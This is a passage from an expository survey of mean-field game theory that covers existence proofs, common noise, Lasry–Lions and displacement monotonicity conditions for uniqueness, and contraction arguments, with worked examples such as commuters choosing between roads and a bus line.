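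Suppose that F and G are bounded, continuous and Lipschitz in x, with the same constant L for every population distribution. Suppose also that σ is positive and the initial distribution has a finite second moment.

We first bound the players' speed. If two players start at different points but have the same velocities and shocks, the distance between them stays constant, so their payoffs differ by at most L(T + 1) times that distance. Hence |∇V| is at most K = L(T + 1), and no player moves faster than K.

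A player's expected displacement between times s and t is therefore at most

K|t − s| + σ√(n|t − s|),

where n is the dimension of the space. This also bounds the distance between ν_s and ν_t, if we measure it by how far mass has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The path cannot jump or oscillate too fast, whatever path we guessed at the start. The same bound on speed limits the second moment of ν_t, so mass cannot escape to infinity.

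Let K* be the set of all paths that start at ν₀ and satisfy these two bounds. K* is convex, and it is compact by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. The procedure maps K* into itself. To show that the procedure is continuous, we substitute V = σ² log U, which makes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation linear. The solution U and its gradient depend continuously on F and G, so a small change in the guessed path changes the optimal velocities, and hence the resulting path, only slightly. Schauder's theorem then gives an equilibrium.

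Lacker gives an example in which payoffs grow too fast for an equilibrium to exist. Let players start at an average position of 1, let T = 1, and let a player moving at velocity α_t lose |α_t|² per unit of time. At the end, each player also loses the squared distance between their position and twice the population's average position. If players expect the final average to be m, they want to end at 2m, but the loss from moving keeps them from going all the way. A player who starts at 1 chooses an average velocity of m − ½, so the population's final average is m + ½. Whatever average players expect, the actual one is higher by ½, so there is no equilibrium.

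In this example, the terminal loss grows with the square of position, and the penalty for movement grows with the square of speed. Lacker's general theorem excludes this case by requiring the penalty for actions to grow at a higher power than the other payoffs. The proof first limits the actions and the coefficients to obtain compactness, and finds an equilibrium of each limited game. It then bounds the average size of the equilibrium actions by comparing them with a fixed action. This bound does not depend on the limits, so a subsequence of the equilibria converges as the limits grow.

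### Forward–backward stochastic equations

Probabilists often follow one representative player instead of solving for V at every point. In the example above, let Y_t = ∇V(t, X_t) be the marginal value of a change in the player's position. The player's optimal velocity is Y_t, and the equilibrium satisfies

dX_t = Y_t dt + σ dW_t, with X₀ distributed according to ν₀,

dY_t = −∇F(X_t, ν_t) dt + Z_t dW_t, with Y_T = ∇G(X_T, ν_T),

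where ν_t is the probability distribution of X_t itself. The position starts from a known distribution and moves forward, while the marginal value is fixed at the end and we work backwards. Y_t may depend only on shocks up to time t, and the process Z, which is part of the solution, describes how Y responds to new shocks. This is the stochastic version of Pontryagin's maximum principle. If F and G are concave in the player's own position, any solution gives an optimal control.

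Possamaï and Tangpi (2022), in *Non-asymptotic convergence rates for mean-field games*, compare this approach, which René Carmona and François Delarue developed for mean-field games, with one based on dynamic programming. The dynamic programming approach uses a backward equation for the value itself instead of the marginal value. It does not cover control problems in which players' preferences are inconsistent over time, but where both approaches apply, it generally needs weaker assumptions. In Possamaï and Tangpi's model, payoffs can depend on the whole history of a player's state and on the distribution of other players' actions. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the terminal payoff is either small or sufficiently smooth.

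Forward–backward equations can also handle constraints on players' final states. In *Mean field games with terminal state constraints*, Campi, Di Persio and Vardanyan (2026) require each player's final state to lie in a given convex set. They treat the final state as the player's choice and impose the starting point as a constraint. They characterise equilibria through a forward–backward system and prove that the system has a unique solution when there is no running cost and the dynamics are linear.

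### Relaxed controls

The proofs so far require a single optimal control that varies continuously with the conjectured path. Lacker avoids this requirement by allowing *relaxed controls*, which specify a probability distribution over actions at each moment. For example, suppose a player can move only at velocity +1 or −1, faces no shocks, and wants to stay at 0. Switching direction more often keeps the player closer to 0, so no switching pattern is optimal. The limit of these patterns is the relaxed control that puts probability ½ on each velocity at all times, and it keeps the player exactly at 0.

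We can describe a player's behaviour by the joint probability distribution of the relaxed control and the path of the state. Suppose the set of actions is compact and the coefficients of the state equation are bounded. For a given path of population distributions, the joint distributions that the player can achieve form a compact convex set, which varies continuously with that path. The expected payoff is linear in the joint distribution, so the optimal joint distributions form a convex set. The best-response map also has a closed graph, so the Fan–Glicksberg version of Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium in relaxed controls. As in Mas-Colell's proof for one-shot games, the argument uses joint distributions to obtain convexity.

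Lacker returns to ordinary controls in two further steps. The first averages the relaxed control at each time and position over all the histories that lead there. By a theorem of Gerard Brunick and Steven Shreve, some process with the averaged control has the same distribution of positions at every time as the original, and the expected payoff is also the same. The second step replaces the remaining mixture with a single action. This requires a convexity condition, which ensures that some action gives the same drift and volatility as the mixture and at least as high a payoff. In the example, this condition fails if only the speeds +1 and −1 are available, but it holds if the player can choose any speed between them, because standing still has the same effect as the mixture. Neither step changes the population distribution at any time, so the result is still an equilibrium.

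This theorem requires less than the argument based on the two differential equations. It allows players to have several optimal controls, and it covers games with no random shocks and games where players control the size of the shocks. If the shocks never vanish and players cannot affect them, the drift and the running payoff may jump as a player's own state changes. The running payoff can then depend on a player's rank in the population, as in a race.

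In return, we learn less about the equilibrium. As with the fixed-point proofs for one-shot games, neither argument limits the number of equilibria or gives a practical way to compute one. But the differential equations give each equilibrium a value function and a density, which we can use to compare two supposed equilibria directly.

### Common noise

Independent shocks average out over the population, but a shock that hits everybody does not. Suppose players are boats, and a random current carries all of them in the same direction:

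dX_t = α_t dt + σ dW_t + σ₀ dB_t,

where the Brownian motion B is the same for every player. This is *common noise*. The population distribution is now random, and consistency requires ν_t to be the distribution of X_t conditional on B.

Sometimes we can remove the common noise by changing coordinates. If payoffs depend only on players' positions relative to one another, we can take an equilibrium of the game without common noise and shift the whole population by the noise term σ₀B_t to get an equilibrium of the game with it. *Translation invariant mean field games with common noise* (2014) proves a general theorem of this kind.

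If payoffs also depend on absolute position, we have to solve the fixed-point problem with a random ν, and compactness fails. A candidate for ν now assigns a path of distributions to every possible outcome of B. Let θ be a function of B that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose the n-th candidate in a sequence puts the whole population at +1 if the n-th binary digit of θ is 1, and at −1 otherwise. For any outcome of B, each candidate is one of only two distributions, but any two candidates in the sequence differ with probability ½. No subsequence converges, so bounds on each path no longer guarantee compactness.

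If we require only the joint distribution of θ and the population's position to converge, the sequence does converge. In the limit, the position is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of θ. For every n, however, θ determines the position, so conditioning on θ does not carry over to the limit. The consistency condition can therefore hold for every term of a sequence and fail in the limit.

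Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games with common noise*, solve this problem by first replacing B in the consistency condition with an approximation that takes only finitely many values. A candidate then consists of finitely many paths of distributions, and the usual bounds make the set of candidates compact. Conditioning on finitely many events of positive probability is also continuous enough for a fixed-point argument. Since players may have several optimal controls, the proof allows relaxed controls and uses Kakutani's theorem. The last step is to refine the approximation and take a limit of the resulting equilibria.

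As in the example with binary digits, the limiting ν may contain randomness that does not come from B. The limit therefore satisfies only the weaker condition that ν is the distribution of X conditional on both B and ν. Carmona and colleagues call this a *weak* solution, and call it *strong* if ν depends on B alone. The additional randomness acts like a public signal, which must not reveal future shocks. It can appear even without common noise. For example, if a game has two equilibria, a public coin toss that selects one gives a weak equilibrium, because everybody responds optimally to the selected distribution. Lacker and Le Flem (2021), in *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise*, note that this method can generally be expected to give only weak equilibria.

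*Mean field games with common noise and degenerate idiosyncratic noise* (2022) applies a similar discretisation to the pair of differential equations. Common noise makes the value function random too, and its equation gains an extra term for unpredictable changes as players learn more about the common shock.

*Mean field games with common noise via Malliavin calculus* (2024) obtains strong equilibria without discretising, for games in which players respond to the population distribution conditional on the current value of the common noise, not its whole path. The proof gets compactness from bounds on the Malliavin derivative, which measures how much a random quantity changes when we slightly alter the path of the noise. These bounds rule out sequences like the binary digits, which respond to ever smaller changes in θ.

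Otherwise, we can try to show afterwards that a weak equilibrium is strong. Carmona and colleagues do this by adapting Toshio Yamada and Shinzo Watanabe's theorem on stochastic differential equations. They show that if any two weak equilibria driven by the same noise must coincide, then the equilibrium depends only on the common noise. They prove this uniqueness under additional assumptions, mainly Lasry–Lions monotonicity.

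## Uniqueness by comparing two equilibria: monotonicity conditions

To prove that a game has only one equilibrium, we can suppose that it has two and compare them. Players in each cannot gain by copying players in the other, because both are equilibria. If crowding makes actions less attractive, adding up these comparisons gives a contradiction unless the two population distributions are the same. Lasry and Lions based their uniqueness theorem on this idea, and most later results adapt it.

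In this literature players usually minimise costs, so let f(x, m) be the cost of action x when the population distribution is m. The cost is *Lasry–Lions monotone* if, for all distributions m₁ and m₂,

∫ (f(x, m₁) − f(x, m₂)) d(m₁ − m₂)(x) ≥ 0.

m₁ − m₂ is positive where m₁ has more mass and negative where it has less. The condition therefore means that when the population shifts from m₂ to m₁, the places that gain mass become more costly relative to those that lose it. In the two-road game, the cost of the bridge is s − 1 when a share s of drivers uses it, and the cost of the old road is constant, so the integral is (s₁ − s₂)². The cost of the bus line, which runs more often when more people use it, is −s, so the integral is −(s₁ − s₂)² and the condition fails.

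### One-shot games

Suppose that all players have the cost f and that m₁ and m₂ are both equilibria. All the mass of m₁ lies on actions that minimise f(·, m₁), and likewise for m₂. Hence

∫ f(x, m₁) dm₁ ≤ ∫ f(x, m₁) dm₂ and ∫ f(x, m₂) dm₂ ≤ ∫ f(x, m₂) dm₁.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

∫ (f(x, m₁) − f(x, m₂)) d(m₁ − m₂)(x) ≤ 0.

If the Lasry–Lions inequality is strict whenever m₁ ≠ m₂, the two equilibria must coincide.

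The argument also works when players differ in their tastes. Suppose a player of type θ chooses x to minimise k(θ, x) + f(x, m). We now compare two equilibrium joint distributions of types and actions, which share the same distribution of types. The average of k under each equilibrium appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the same inequality as before. The population distribution of actions is therefore unique whatever k is.

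If the Lasry–Lions inequality is not strict, there may be several equilibria. Suppose each player chooses a number x between −1 and 1, and the cost is x times the population's average choice. The integral is then the squared difference between the two averages. The average must be zero in equilibrium, because otherwise everyone would choose the endpoint with the opposite sign. When the average is zero, every action has zero cost, so every distribution with average zero is an equilibrium. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) covers this case with an intermediate condition, which requires the inequality to be strict whenever the functions f(·, m₁) and f(·, m₂) differ. Any two equilibria then give players the same costs, even if the distributions differ.

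### Crowding that affects players differently

The cancellation fails if some players mind crowding more than others. A shift in the population then changes players' costs by different amounts, and the sum over all players can have either sign. Milchtaich's proof that crowding games have a unique population distribution avoids this problem by comparing each player's payoffs only with that player's own payoffs.

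Suppose there are two equilibria, E and E′. Let S be the set of actions that more players choose in E than in E′, and let B be the group of players who are strictly better off in E′.

- In E, almost all players who choose an action in S belong to B. The same action is less crowded in E′ and so gives them more there, and their equilibrium payoff in E′ is at least that high.
- In E′, almost all players in B choose an action in S. Any other action is no more crowded in E than in E′, so a player who chose it in E′ could do at least as well in E.

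The share of players choosing actions in S is therefore at most the size of B in E and at least that size in E′. If S contained any action, this share would be larger in E than in E′, which is a contradiction. So no action is more popular in E than in E′, and since the shares sum to one, each action has the same share in both equilibria.

This proof doesn't determine which players take which action. Suppose there are two identical bridges, each worth 1 minus its share of drivers. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each bridge and every driver has two best responses, so it doesn't matter which half takes which bridge. Suppose we pick one of these equilibria and lower each driver's payoff from the bridge they don't use by 1/n. These choices are still an equilibrium, but every driver has only one best response, however large n is. Milchtaich shows that the average number of best responses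 is discontinuous in this way at every game with several equilibria. Small changes to a game can make this average fall abruptly but not rise abruptly. A function with this property on a complete metric space is generically continuous, so games with several equilibria are exceptional.

The result has a consequence for ecology. If the players are animals of several species, each looking for food in one of n habitats, then generically fewer than n species find more than one habitat equally good. Each indifference is an equation between payoffs, and only n − 1 of the habitats' shares can vary freely, so more than n − 1 such equations can hold only by coincidence.

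### Comparing two equilibria over time

We can write the continuous-time game from the existence proof in terms of costs by setting f = −F, g = −G and u = −V. Moving at velocity α still costs ½|α|² per unit of time, and u(t, x) is the lowest expected cost from time t onwards, starting at x. The two equations become

−∂_t u − (σ²/2)Δu + H(∇u) = f(x, m_t), with u(T, x) = g(x, m_T),

∂_t m = (σ²/2)Δm + div(m ∇H(∇u)), starting from m₀.

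Here H(p) = ½|p|² is the *Hamiltonian*, the maximum of −a·p − ½|a|² over velocities a. The best velocity is −∇H(∇u) = −∇u.

Suppose that (u₁, m₁) and (u₂, m₂) are two solutions with the same initial distribution, and that f and g are both Lasry–Lions monotone. Define

φ(t) = ∫ (u₁ − u₂) d(m₁ − m₂).

The distributions are equal at time 0, so φ(0) = 0. At time T, φ(T) is the Lasry–Lions integral for g, so φ(T) ≥ 0. We find φ′ by differentiating under the integral and substituting the equations.

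- The noise terms cancel when we integrate by parts.
- The Hamiltonian terms weighted by m₁ add up to H(∇u₁) − H(∇u₂) − ∇H(∇u₁)·(∇u₁ − ∇u₂). A convex function lies above its tangents, so this is at most zero. For our H, it is exactly −½|∇u₁ − ∇u₂|².
- The terms weighted by m₂ give the same expression.
- What remains is minus the Lasry–Lions integral for f.

Altogether,

φ′(t) = −½ ∫ |∇u₁ − ∇u₂|² d(m₁ + m₂) − ∫ (f(x, m₁) − f(x, m₂)) d(m₁ − m₂) ≤ 0.

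So φ starts at zero, never increases, and ends at or above zero. It must therefore be zero throughout, and so must both terms of φ′. Hence ∇u₁ = ∇u₂ wherever there are players in either equilibrium. Players move with the same velocities from the same starting distribution in both equilibria, so m₁ = m₂. The costs are then also the same, so u₁ = u₂. Because the cost of movement is strictly convex, f and g need only satisfy the weak inequality.

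The calculation requires u to be differentiable wherever there are players. Suppose there is no noise, everybody starts at 0, T = 1, f = 0, and the terminal cost is −|x|, whatever the others do. The Lasry–Lions integrals are all zero, so the condition holds. A player who ends at distance r has total cost ½r² − r, which is lowest at r = 1 in either direction, so any split of the population between left and right is an equilibrium. The value function is −|x| − (1 − t)/2, which has a kink at 0, where all the players start. If the players start spread out over an interval, those at the kink have zero mass, and the equilibrium is unique.

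Mészáros and Mou (2021), in *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity*, write that with individual noise, the Lasry–Lions condition is enough for uniqueness when costs depend smoothly on the whole distribution. Without noise, it gives uniqueness among solutions in which the population has a bounded density.

### What must not depend on the population

We can also repeat the one-shot proof by treating a player's whole plan of movement as one action. The expected cost of movement then replaces k, the part of the cost that depends only on the player, and cancels for the same reason.

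This cancellation requires the cost of movement to be independent of the population. If walking through a crowd takes more effort, following the plan from one equilibrium has a different movement cost in the other equilibrium's population, and the difference remains in the sum. The standard proof therefore needs a separable Hamiltonian, H₀(x, p) − f(x, m), in which no term depends on both p and the distribution m.

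The dynamics must not depend on the population either. Players who adopt the strategy from the other equilibrium must end up with the same distribution as the players in that equilibrium. If machines break down more often when many others are working, the same repair strategy leads to different distributions against different populations, and the argument no longer compares m₁ with m₂. Guo and Laurière therefore define Lasry–Lions monotonicity in discrete time to require that transition probabilities do not depend on the population. They also require a strict inequality for the joint distributions of states and actions. These distributions are then unique in every period, and the strategy is unique too if there is only one best response to them.

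Cecchin, Di Persio and Fraccarolo (2026), in *A Uniqueness Result for Finite-State Mean Field Games with Non-Separable Hamiltonian*, show how much the population can affect the dynamics before the proof breaks down. There are d states. A player in state x chooses a rate a_y of jumping to each other state y, at a cost of ½Σa_y². The player also jumps to each of these states at an additional rate b(x, μ), which depends on the population distribution μ. Differentiating φ now produces an extra term that can have either sign. The theorem requires the other terms to outweigh it. Writing ‖·‖ for the sum of absolute values and D for the largest difference in u between two states at any time, its hypotheses for all distributions μ and μ′ are as follows:

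- Σ_x (f(x, μ) − f(x, μ′))(μ(x) − μ′(x)) ≥ C‖μ − μ′‖², for some constant C.
- The terminal cost g is Lasry–Lions monotone.
- The rate b is non-negative, and |b(x, μ) − b(x, μ′)| ≤ L (∏_{z≠x} μ(z) + ∏_{z≠x} μ′(z)) ‖μ − μ′‖.
- C > d(d − 1)(9L² + 2DL).

The products in the third hypothesis make b insensitive to the population when any state other than x is nearly empty. In the proof, the helpful term from the convexity of H is weighted by μ(x), so it is small in states with few players, and the harmful term must be small there too.

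D depends on the solution, so we need a bound for it. The general bound grows with the horizon T. If b is always at least κ > 0, however, Cecchin and colleagues show that D is at most the larger of L_f/(κd) and L_g, where L_f and L_g are the largest differences in f and g between two states. Take two states, f(x, μ) = cμ(x), g = 0, and b(x, μ) = 1 + βμ(y)², where y is the other state. Then C = c/2, L = β/2 and D ≤ c/2, and the last hypothesis holds if

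c(½ − β) > 4.5β².

For β = 0.1 we need c > 0.1125. For β ≥ ½, no c is large enough, because a higher crowding cost also increases the bound on D. With this method, at least, a stronger dislike of crowds therefore cannot always compensate for dynamics that depend on the population.

### Displacement monotonicity

Another condition compares marginal costs instead of costs. A cost f is *displacement monotone* if

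E[(∇f(X₁, m₁) − ∇f(X₂, m₂))·(X₁ − X₂)] ≥ 0

for all random positions X₁ and X₂ with distributions m₁ and m₂, however the two are correlated. The gradient is with respect to the player's own position. We can think of X₁ and X₂ as the positions of the same player in two situations. If everybody moves from X₂ to X₁, the marginal cost of going further in the same direction must not fall on average.

Lasry–Lions monotonicity and displacement monotonicity correspond to different ways of getting from one distribution to another, and neither implies the other. Suppose everybody is at 0 in one distribution and at 2 in the other. Reweighting halfway between them puts half the players at each point, while moving the players halfway puts everybody at 1. *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022) notes that, when the costs derive from a single function of the distribution, Lasry–Lions monotonicity means that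 this function is convex under reweighting, and displacement monotonicity means that it is convex under movement.

To prove uniqueness in the dynamic game, we follow the same player, with the same starting point and the same shocks, through two supposed equilibria. Let X₁ and X₂ be the player's positions, and let Y₁ = ∇u₁(t, X₁) and Y₂ = ∇u₂(t, X₂) be the marginal costs of changing them. The velocities are −Y₁ and −Y₂. Since the shocks cancel in X₁ − X₂, the forward–backward equations give

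d/dt E[(X₁ − X₂)·(Y₁ − Y₂)] = −E|Y₁ − Y₂|² − E[(∇f(X₁, m₁) − ∇f(X₂, m₂))·(X₁ − X₂)].

If f is displacement monotone, the right-hand side is at most zero. The expectation on the left is zero at time 0, because X₁ = X₂ then. If g is also displacement monotone, the expectation is at least zero at time T, where Y₁ and Y₂ are the gradients of g. So the expectation is zero at all times, Y₁ = Y₂, and the player moves identically in both equilibria.

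Noise plays no part in this argument. Displacement monotonicity also makes costs convex in a player's own position, which rules out kinks like the one in the terminal cost −|x|. According to Mészáros and Mou, the condition first appeared in mean-field games under another name, in work on common noise. *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* (2021) extended it to Hamiltonians that are not separable, but needed individual noise. Mészáros and Mou remove that requirement and weaken the condition. For a general running cost L(x, v, m), where v is the player's velocity, they require

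E[(∇ₓL₁ − ∇ₓL₂)·(X₁ − X₂) + (∇ᵥL₁ − ∇ᵥL₂)·(Z₁ − Z₂)] ≥ 0,

where L₁ and L₂ stand for L at (X₁, Z₁, m₁) and (X₂, Z₂, m₂), and Z₁ and Z₂ are any random velocities. The cost of moving may then depend on the crowd. They also prove a stability result: if two populations start close together, their equilibrium paths stay within a constant multiple of the initial distance, with a constant that depends only on T and the costs.

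### A quadratic example

We can compare the two conditions on the cost

f(x, m) = (q/2)x² − c·x·m̄,

where m̄ is the average position under m. A positive q draws players towards 0. A positive c draws them to the same side as the average player, and a negative c pushes them to the other side.

In the Lasry–Lions integral, the term with q cancels because it does not depend on m. The integral is −c(m̄₁ − m̄₂)², so the condition holds exactly when c ≤ 0. For displacement monotonicity, let D = X₁ − X₂. The expectation is

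q E[D²] − c(E[D])² = q Var(D) + (q − c)(E[D])².

We can choose the variance and the mean of D separately, so the condition holds exactly when q ≥ 0 and c ≤ q. The table gives the equilibria of the one-shot game in which players choose x between −1 and 1.

| q | c | Lasry–Lions | Displacement | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | yes | yes | everyone at 0 |
| 1 | ½ | no | yes | everyone at 0 |
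| −1 | −1 | yes | no | half at −1, half at 1 |
| 1 | 2 | no | no | everyone at −1, everyone at 0, or everyone at 1 |

With q = 1 and c = ½, each player's best choice is half the average. Players imitate one another, but the pull towards 0 is stronger. With q = −1 and c = −1, players want to be far from 0 and on the less popular side. Their costs are concave, so displacement monotonicity fails, but the equilibrium is unique because players prefer to avoid the majority. With q = 1 and c = 2, the best choice is twice the average, or the nearest endpoint if twice the average lies outside the interval, and the game has three equilibria.

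### Discounting can create monotonicity

A game played over time with the same quadratic cost, q = 1 and c = 2, can have many equilibria. Suppose there is no terminal cost, the average position starts at 0, and T = π/2. The equilibrium conditions for the average reduce to m̄″ = −m̄ with m̄(0) = 0 and m̄′(T) = 0, so m̄(t) = A sin t is a solution for every real A.

Discounting can remove this multiplicity. Continelli, De Bernardi and colleagues (2026), in *On Monotonicity in Mean Field Games Induced by Discount Factor Transformations*, study players with an infinite horizon who minimise the expected value of

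∫₀^∞ e^{−λt} (L(X_t, α_t, m_t)/δ + f(X_t, m_t)) dt.

Here λ is the discount rate, and a larger δ makes movement cheaper. They allow f to violate displacement monotonicity by a limited amount, so that for some constant C the expectation in its definition is at least −C·E|X₁ − X₂|². If L = ½|α|², the equilibrium is unique when

λ²/(4δ) ≥ C.

The proof rescales positions by e^{−λt/2}, which absorbs the discounting. In the new variables, each player has an additional cost of λ²|x|²/(8δ), whose curvature of λ²/(4δ) is enough to offset the violation of monotonicity.

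In our example, C = 1, so with δ = 1 we need λ ≥ 2. We can check this directly, because the average now satisfies m̄″ = λm̄′ − m̄. For λ = 2.5, the solutions are combinations of e^{t/2} and e^{2t}. The second grows so fast that discounted costs diverge, so the only equilibrium path is m̄(0)e^{t/2}, which stays at 0 if the average starts there.

For a general L, the condition is

(λ²/4δ) h(κ) ≥ 3λ/(2δK) + 2K/δ + 3K²/(δh(κ)) + C, with h(κ) = κ − |κ − 1|,

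where κ > 0 measures how strongly convex L is in the velocity and K depends on the Lipschitz constants of its gradient. L need not be separable, and there may or may not be noise. Continelli and colleagues also prove existence when λ is large enough, under smoothness and growth conditions. When L = ½|α|², these include that f is Lipschitz in x and that its second derivatives in x are bounded, with a lower bound no less than −λ²/(4δ). An earlier paper had already shown that a large discount rate gives uniqueness without monotone costs, but only for separable games with noise. They identify displacement monotonicity of the rescaled game as the reason.

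### Existence and uniqueness from one argument

So far we have used monotonicity only to rule out a second equilibrium, but it can also help find one. In the two-road game, the function s − F(1 − s) was continuous and strictly increasing, and it changed sign, so it had exactly one zero. *Monotone operators* extend this reasoning to infinitely many dimensions. An operator A is monotone if the inner product of A(z₁) − A(z₂) with z₁ − z₂ is never negative.

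Ismatov (2025), in *A Monotone–Operator Proof of Existence and Uniqueness*, explains the method for a stationary game without noise. The state space is a torus, which is a cube with opposite faces joined, and the equations are

−u − H(∇u, m) − V = 0 and m − div(m ∂ₚH(∇u, m)) = 1.

V is a given bounded function of position. In the second equation, new players arrive evenly over the torus at rate 1 and existing players leave at rate 1. (Ismatov writes this equation with ∇u in place of ∂ₚH, which differs by a factor of 2 in the main example, but the operator in the proof uses ∂ₚH.) The hypotheses on H, which must be continuously differentiable, are these:

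- H(p, m) is convex in p and does not increase with m.
- (H(p₂, m₂) − H(p₁, m₁))(m₁ − m₂) + (m₁∂ₚH(p₁, m₁) − m₂∂ₚH(p₂, m₂))·(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0, with strict inequality if the two pairs differ and m₁ + m₂ > 0.
- |H| + |∂ₚH|² is at most a constant times 1 + |p|² + m².

Let A(m, u) consist of the left-hand sides of the two equations, with the 1 moved over, so that solutions are zeros of A. When we compare two solutions, the terms that contain u without its gradient cancel, and the second hypothesis makes A monotone. For H(p, m) = |p|² − m, the expression in that hypothesis equals

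(m₁ − m₂)² + (m₁ + m₂)|p₁ − p₂|².

The integral of this expression must be zero for any two solutions, so their densities are equal everywhere and their gradients of u are equal wherever there are players. The first equation then implies that u is also the same there.

For existence, we add ε times a strongly monotone operator to A, which gives a problem with exactly one solution. We then bound these solutions independently of ε and let ε tend to zero. The solutions converge only weakly, but monotonicity lets us show that the limit is a zero of A. The comparison is complete, but the existence part is closer to a sketch. It assumes only that m and ∇u are square-integrable, which does not guarantee that m|∇u|² has a finite integral. Ismatov presents the paper as an introduction to a more general theory by Rita Ferreira, Diogo Gomes and Melih Ucer, which is a better source for the existence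 claim.

### Congestion, imitation and other conditions

Lasry–Lions monotonicity suits games in which players avoid one another. In Guo and Laurière's example, the reward for a state and action falls by λ times the share of players with that state and action. The sum in their condition is then −λ times the squared distance between the two distributions, so it is never positive, as the condition requires for rewards.

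Their counterexample is a herd of animals avoiding predators, where an animal is safest with the group. If the whole herd is at location i or at location j, with safety rewards rⁱ and rʲ, the sum is rⁱ + rʲ, which is positive and so has the wrong sign. When two locations are equally safe and better than all others, the herd can gather at either one in equilibrium. Many economic models have a similar structure, such as those where a product is worth more to each user if others use it too.

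Prices can cause difficulties even when players compete, because they depend on players' actions as well as their states. Suppose each player sells a stock of one good over a fixed period. If q is the player's rate of sale and Q the average rate, the player pays ℓ(q + εQ) per unit of time, plus a final cost g that depends on the unsold stock. *New Uniqueness Results For A Mean Field Game Of Controls* (2024) shows that Q is unique if ℓ is strictly convex and g is convex, although this cost is not Lasry–Lions monotone in general. Earlier results required ε to be very small. Q is unique because q + εQ stays constant over time on an optimal path, and players who expect others to sell more in total do not sell more in total themselves. Two equilibria therefore cannot have different total sales. When the player's cost is minus the revenue, −qP(q + εQ), neither Lasry–Lions nor displacement monotonicity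 holds.

That proof checks that the best-response map for Q is monotone, and Graber and Mészáros extend this idea. One can write a mean-field game as a fixed-point problem for the whole distribution, for a summary such as an average, or for the players' random positions, and each version has its own monotonicity condition. Graber and Mészáros obtain two new conditions this way, in addition to the known Lasry–Lions and displacement monotonicity conditions, and show that none of the four implies any of the others. They expect that there are more to find.

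Jackson and Mészáros (2026), in *Unconditional Well-Posedness of the Master Equation for Monotone Mean Field Games*, treat games in which costs depend on the joint distribution of positions and velocities. Players must then guess one another's current velocities as well as future positions, which adds a fixed-point problem at every moment. Under either of the two standard conditions on L, this problem has exactly one solution, which depends smoothly on the data. Earlier work on such games mostly assumed this.

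A game can also have a unique equilibrium because its players differ enough. The bus line, worth s to every commuter if a share s take it, had three equilibria when everybody valued the old road at 0.4. Suppose instead that this value, t, is uniformly distributed across commuters between −1 and 2. A third of commuters then always take the bus and a third never do. The rest take it if t < s, so the equilibrium condition is s = (1 + s)/3, and s = ½ is the only solution. Costs still violate the Lasry–Lions condition, because the bus improves as more people use it. But if commuters expect the share on the bus to be 30 percentage points higher, only another 10 per cent of commuters switch to it.

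## Uniqueness by contraction when interaction is weak or time is short

For the bus line with varied commuters, the best-response map is Φ(s) = (1 + s)/3, which reduces the distance between any two conjectured shares to a third. A map that shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor greater than 1 is a *contraction*.

### Banach's fixed-point theorem

Stefan Banach's theorem of 1922 is about a map Φ from a complete metric space to itself. (In a complete space, every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit.) Suppose that for some q < 1,

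d(Φ(x), Φ(y)) ≤ q·d(x, y) for all x and y.

Then Φ has exactly one fixed point x*, and the sequence x₀, x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁), … converges to it from any starting point. Φ cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to reduce the distance between them while leaving both unchanged. Each step of the sequence is at most q times as long as the one before, so the sequence converges, and its limit is a fixed point because Φ is continuous.

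Adding up the remaining steps gives an error bound:

d(x_k, x*) ≤ q^k/(1 − q) · d(x₀, x₁).

For the bus line, starting from s = 0, the shares are 0.333, 0.444, 0.481 and so on. After five rounds, the bound guarantees that the share is within about 0.2 percentage points of the equilibrium, 1/2.

The equilibrium is also stable under small changes to the game. If another map differs from Φ by at most ε everywhere, its fixed points lie within ε/(1 − q) of x*. For example, if a higher fare lowers the bus's share by one percentage point at every conjecture, the equilibrium share falls by 1.5 points.

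Kakutani's theorem gives none of these results, but it covers set-valued maps and allows players to respond strongly to small changes. Banach's theorem, however, needs neither compactness nor convexity.

### Two sensitivities

The best-response map takes a conjecture to a strategy, and then the strategy to a new distribution. If a change of size d in the conjecture changes the strategy by at most L₁d, and a change of size d in the strategy changes the distribution by at most L₂d, then the map is a contraction when L₁L₂ < 1.

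In the machine example, the repair probability is p = 0.9 − 0.8m, so L₁ = 0.8. The long-run share of working machines, p/(p + 0.1), has slope 0.1/(p + 0.1)², which reaches 2.5 at p = 0.1, so the product of L₁ and the slope can be as high as 2. But whatever share firms expect, the resulting share is between 0.5 and 0.9, and if they expect a share in that range, the result is between 0.64 and 0.84. Any equilibrium must therefore lie in this smaller range, where the product is always below 0.75, so the equilibrium at m = 0.75 is unique.

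Guo and Laurière prove a general version for games with finitely many states and actions. Their bound on the second sensitivity is

L₂ = Σ_{k=0}^{T} (L_P + |S||A|)^k,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and L_P measures how strongly transition probabilities depend on the population. With two states, two actions, T = 3 and L_P = 0, this is already 85, so L₁ would have to be below 1/85.

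The theorem also assumes that the best response is always unique. With finitely many actions, some optimal strategy is pure, so a unique best response must be one of finitely many pure strategies. It can then change only by jumping, which the bound on L₁ rules out. The theorem therefore covers only games in which optimal play does not depend on the population, such as those with a dominant action.

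Contraction is more useful when players choose from a continuum of actions, or when differences between players smooth the total response. In the two-road game, raising the conjectured share s lowers the cut-off type 1 − s by the same amount, and the density of types near the cut-off determines how many drivers switch. If this density is at most some q < 1 everywhere, the map is a contraction.

### The condition of Huang, Malhamé and Caines

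Huang, Malhamé and Caines used a contraction to prove uniqueness in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Bensoussan, Sung and colleagues (2014), in *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games*, restate their condition for identical players. In a simple case, a player's position follows

dX_t = b u_t dt + σ dW_t,

and the player chooses the control u to minimise

E ∫₀ᵀ ( (X_t − γz_t)² + r u_t² ) dt,

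where z_t is the population's average position. Players want to be at γ times the average, and r is the cost of control. Let b > 0 and k = b/√r.

Suppose players raise their conjecture of the average by 1 at all times. At time s, each player anticipates the new targets and adds k²γ ∫_s^T E(s, τ) dτ to their velocity. Here E(s, τ) = cosh(k(T − τ))/cosh(k(T − s)) is the part of a displacement at time s that remains at time τ under optimal play. By time t, these changes have moved the average player by

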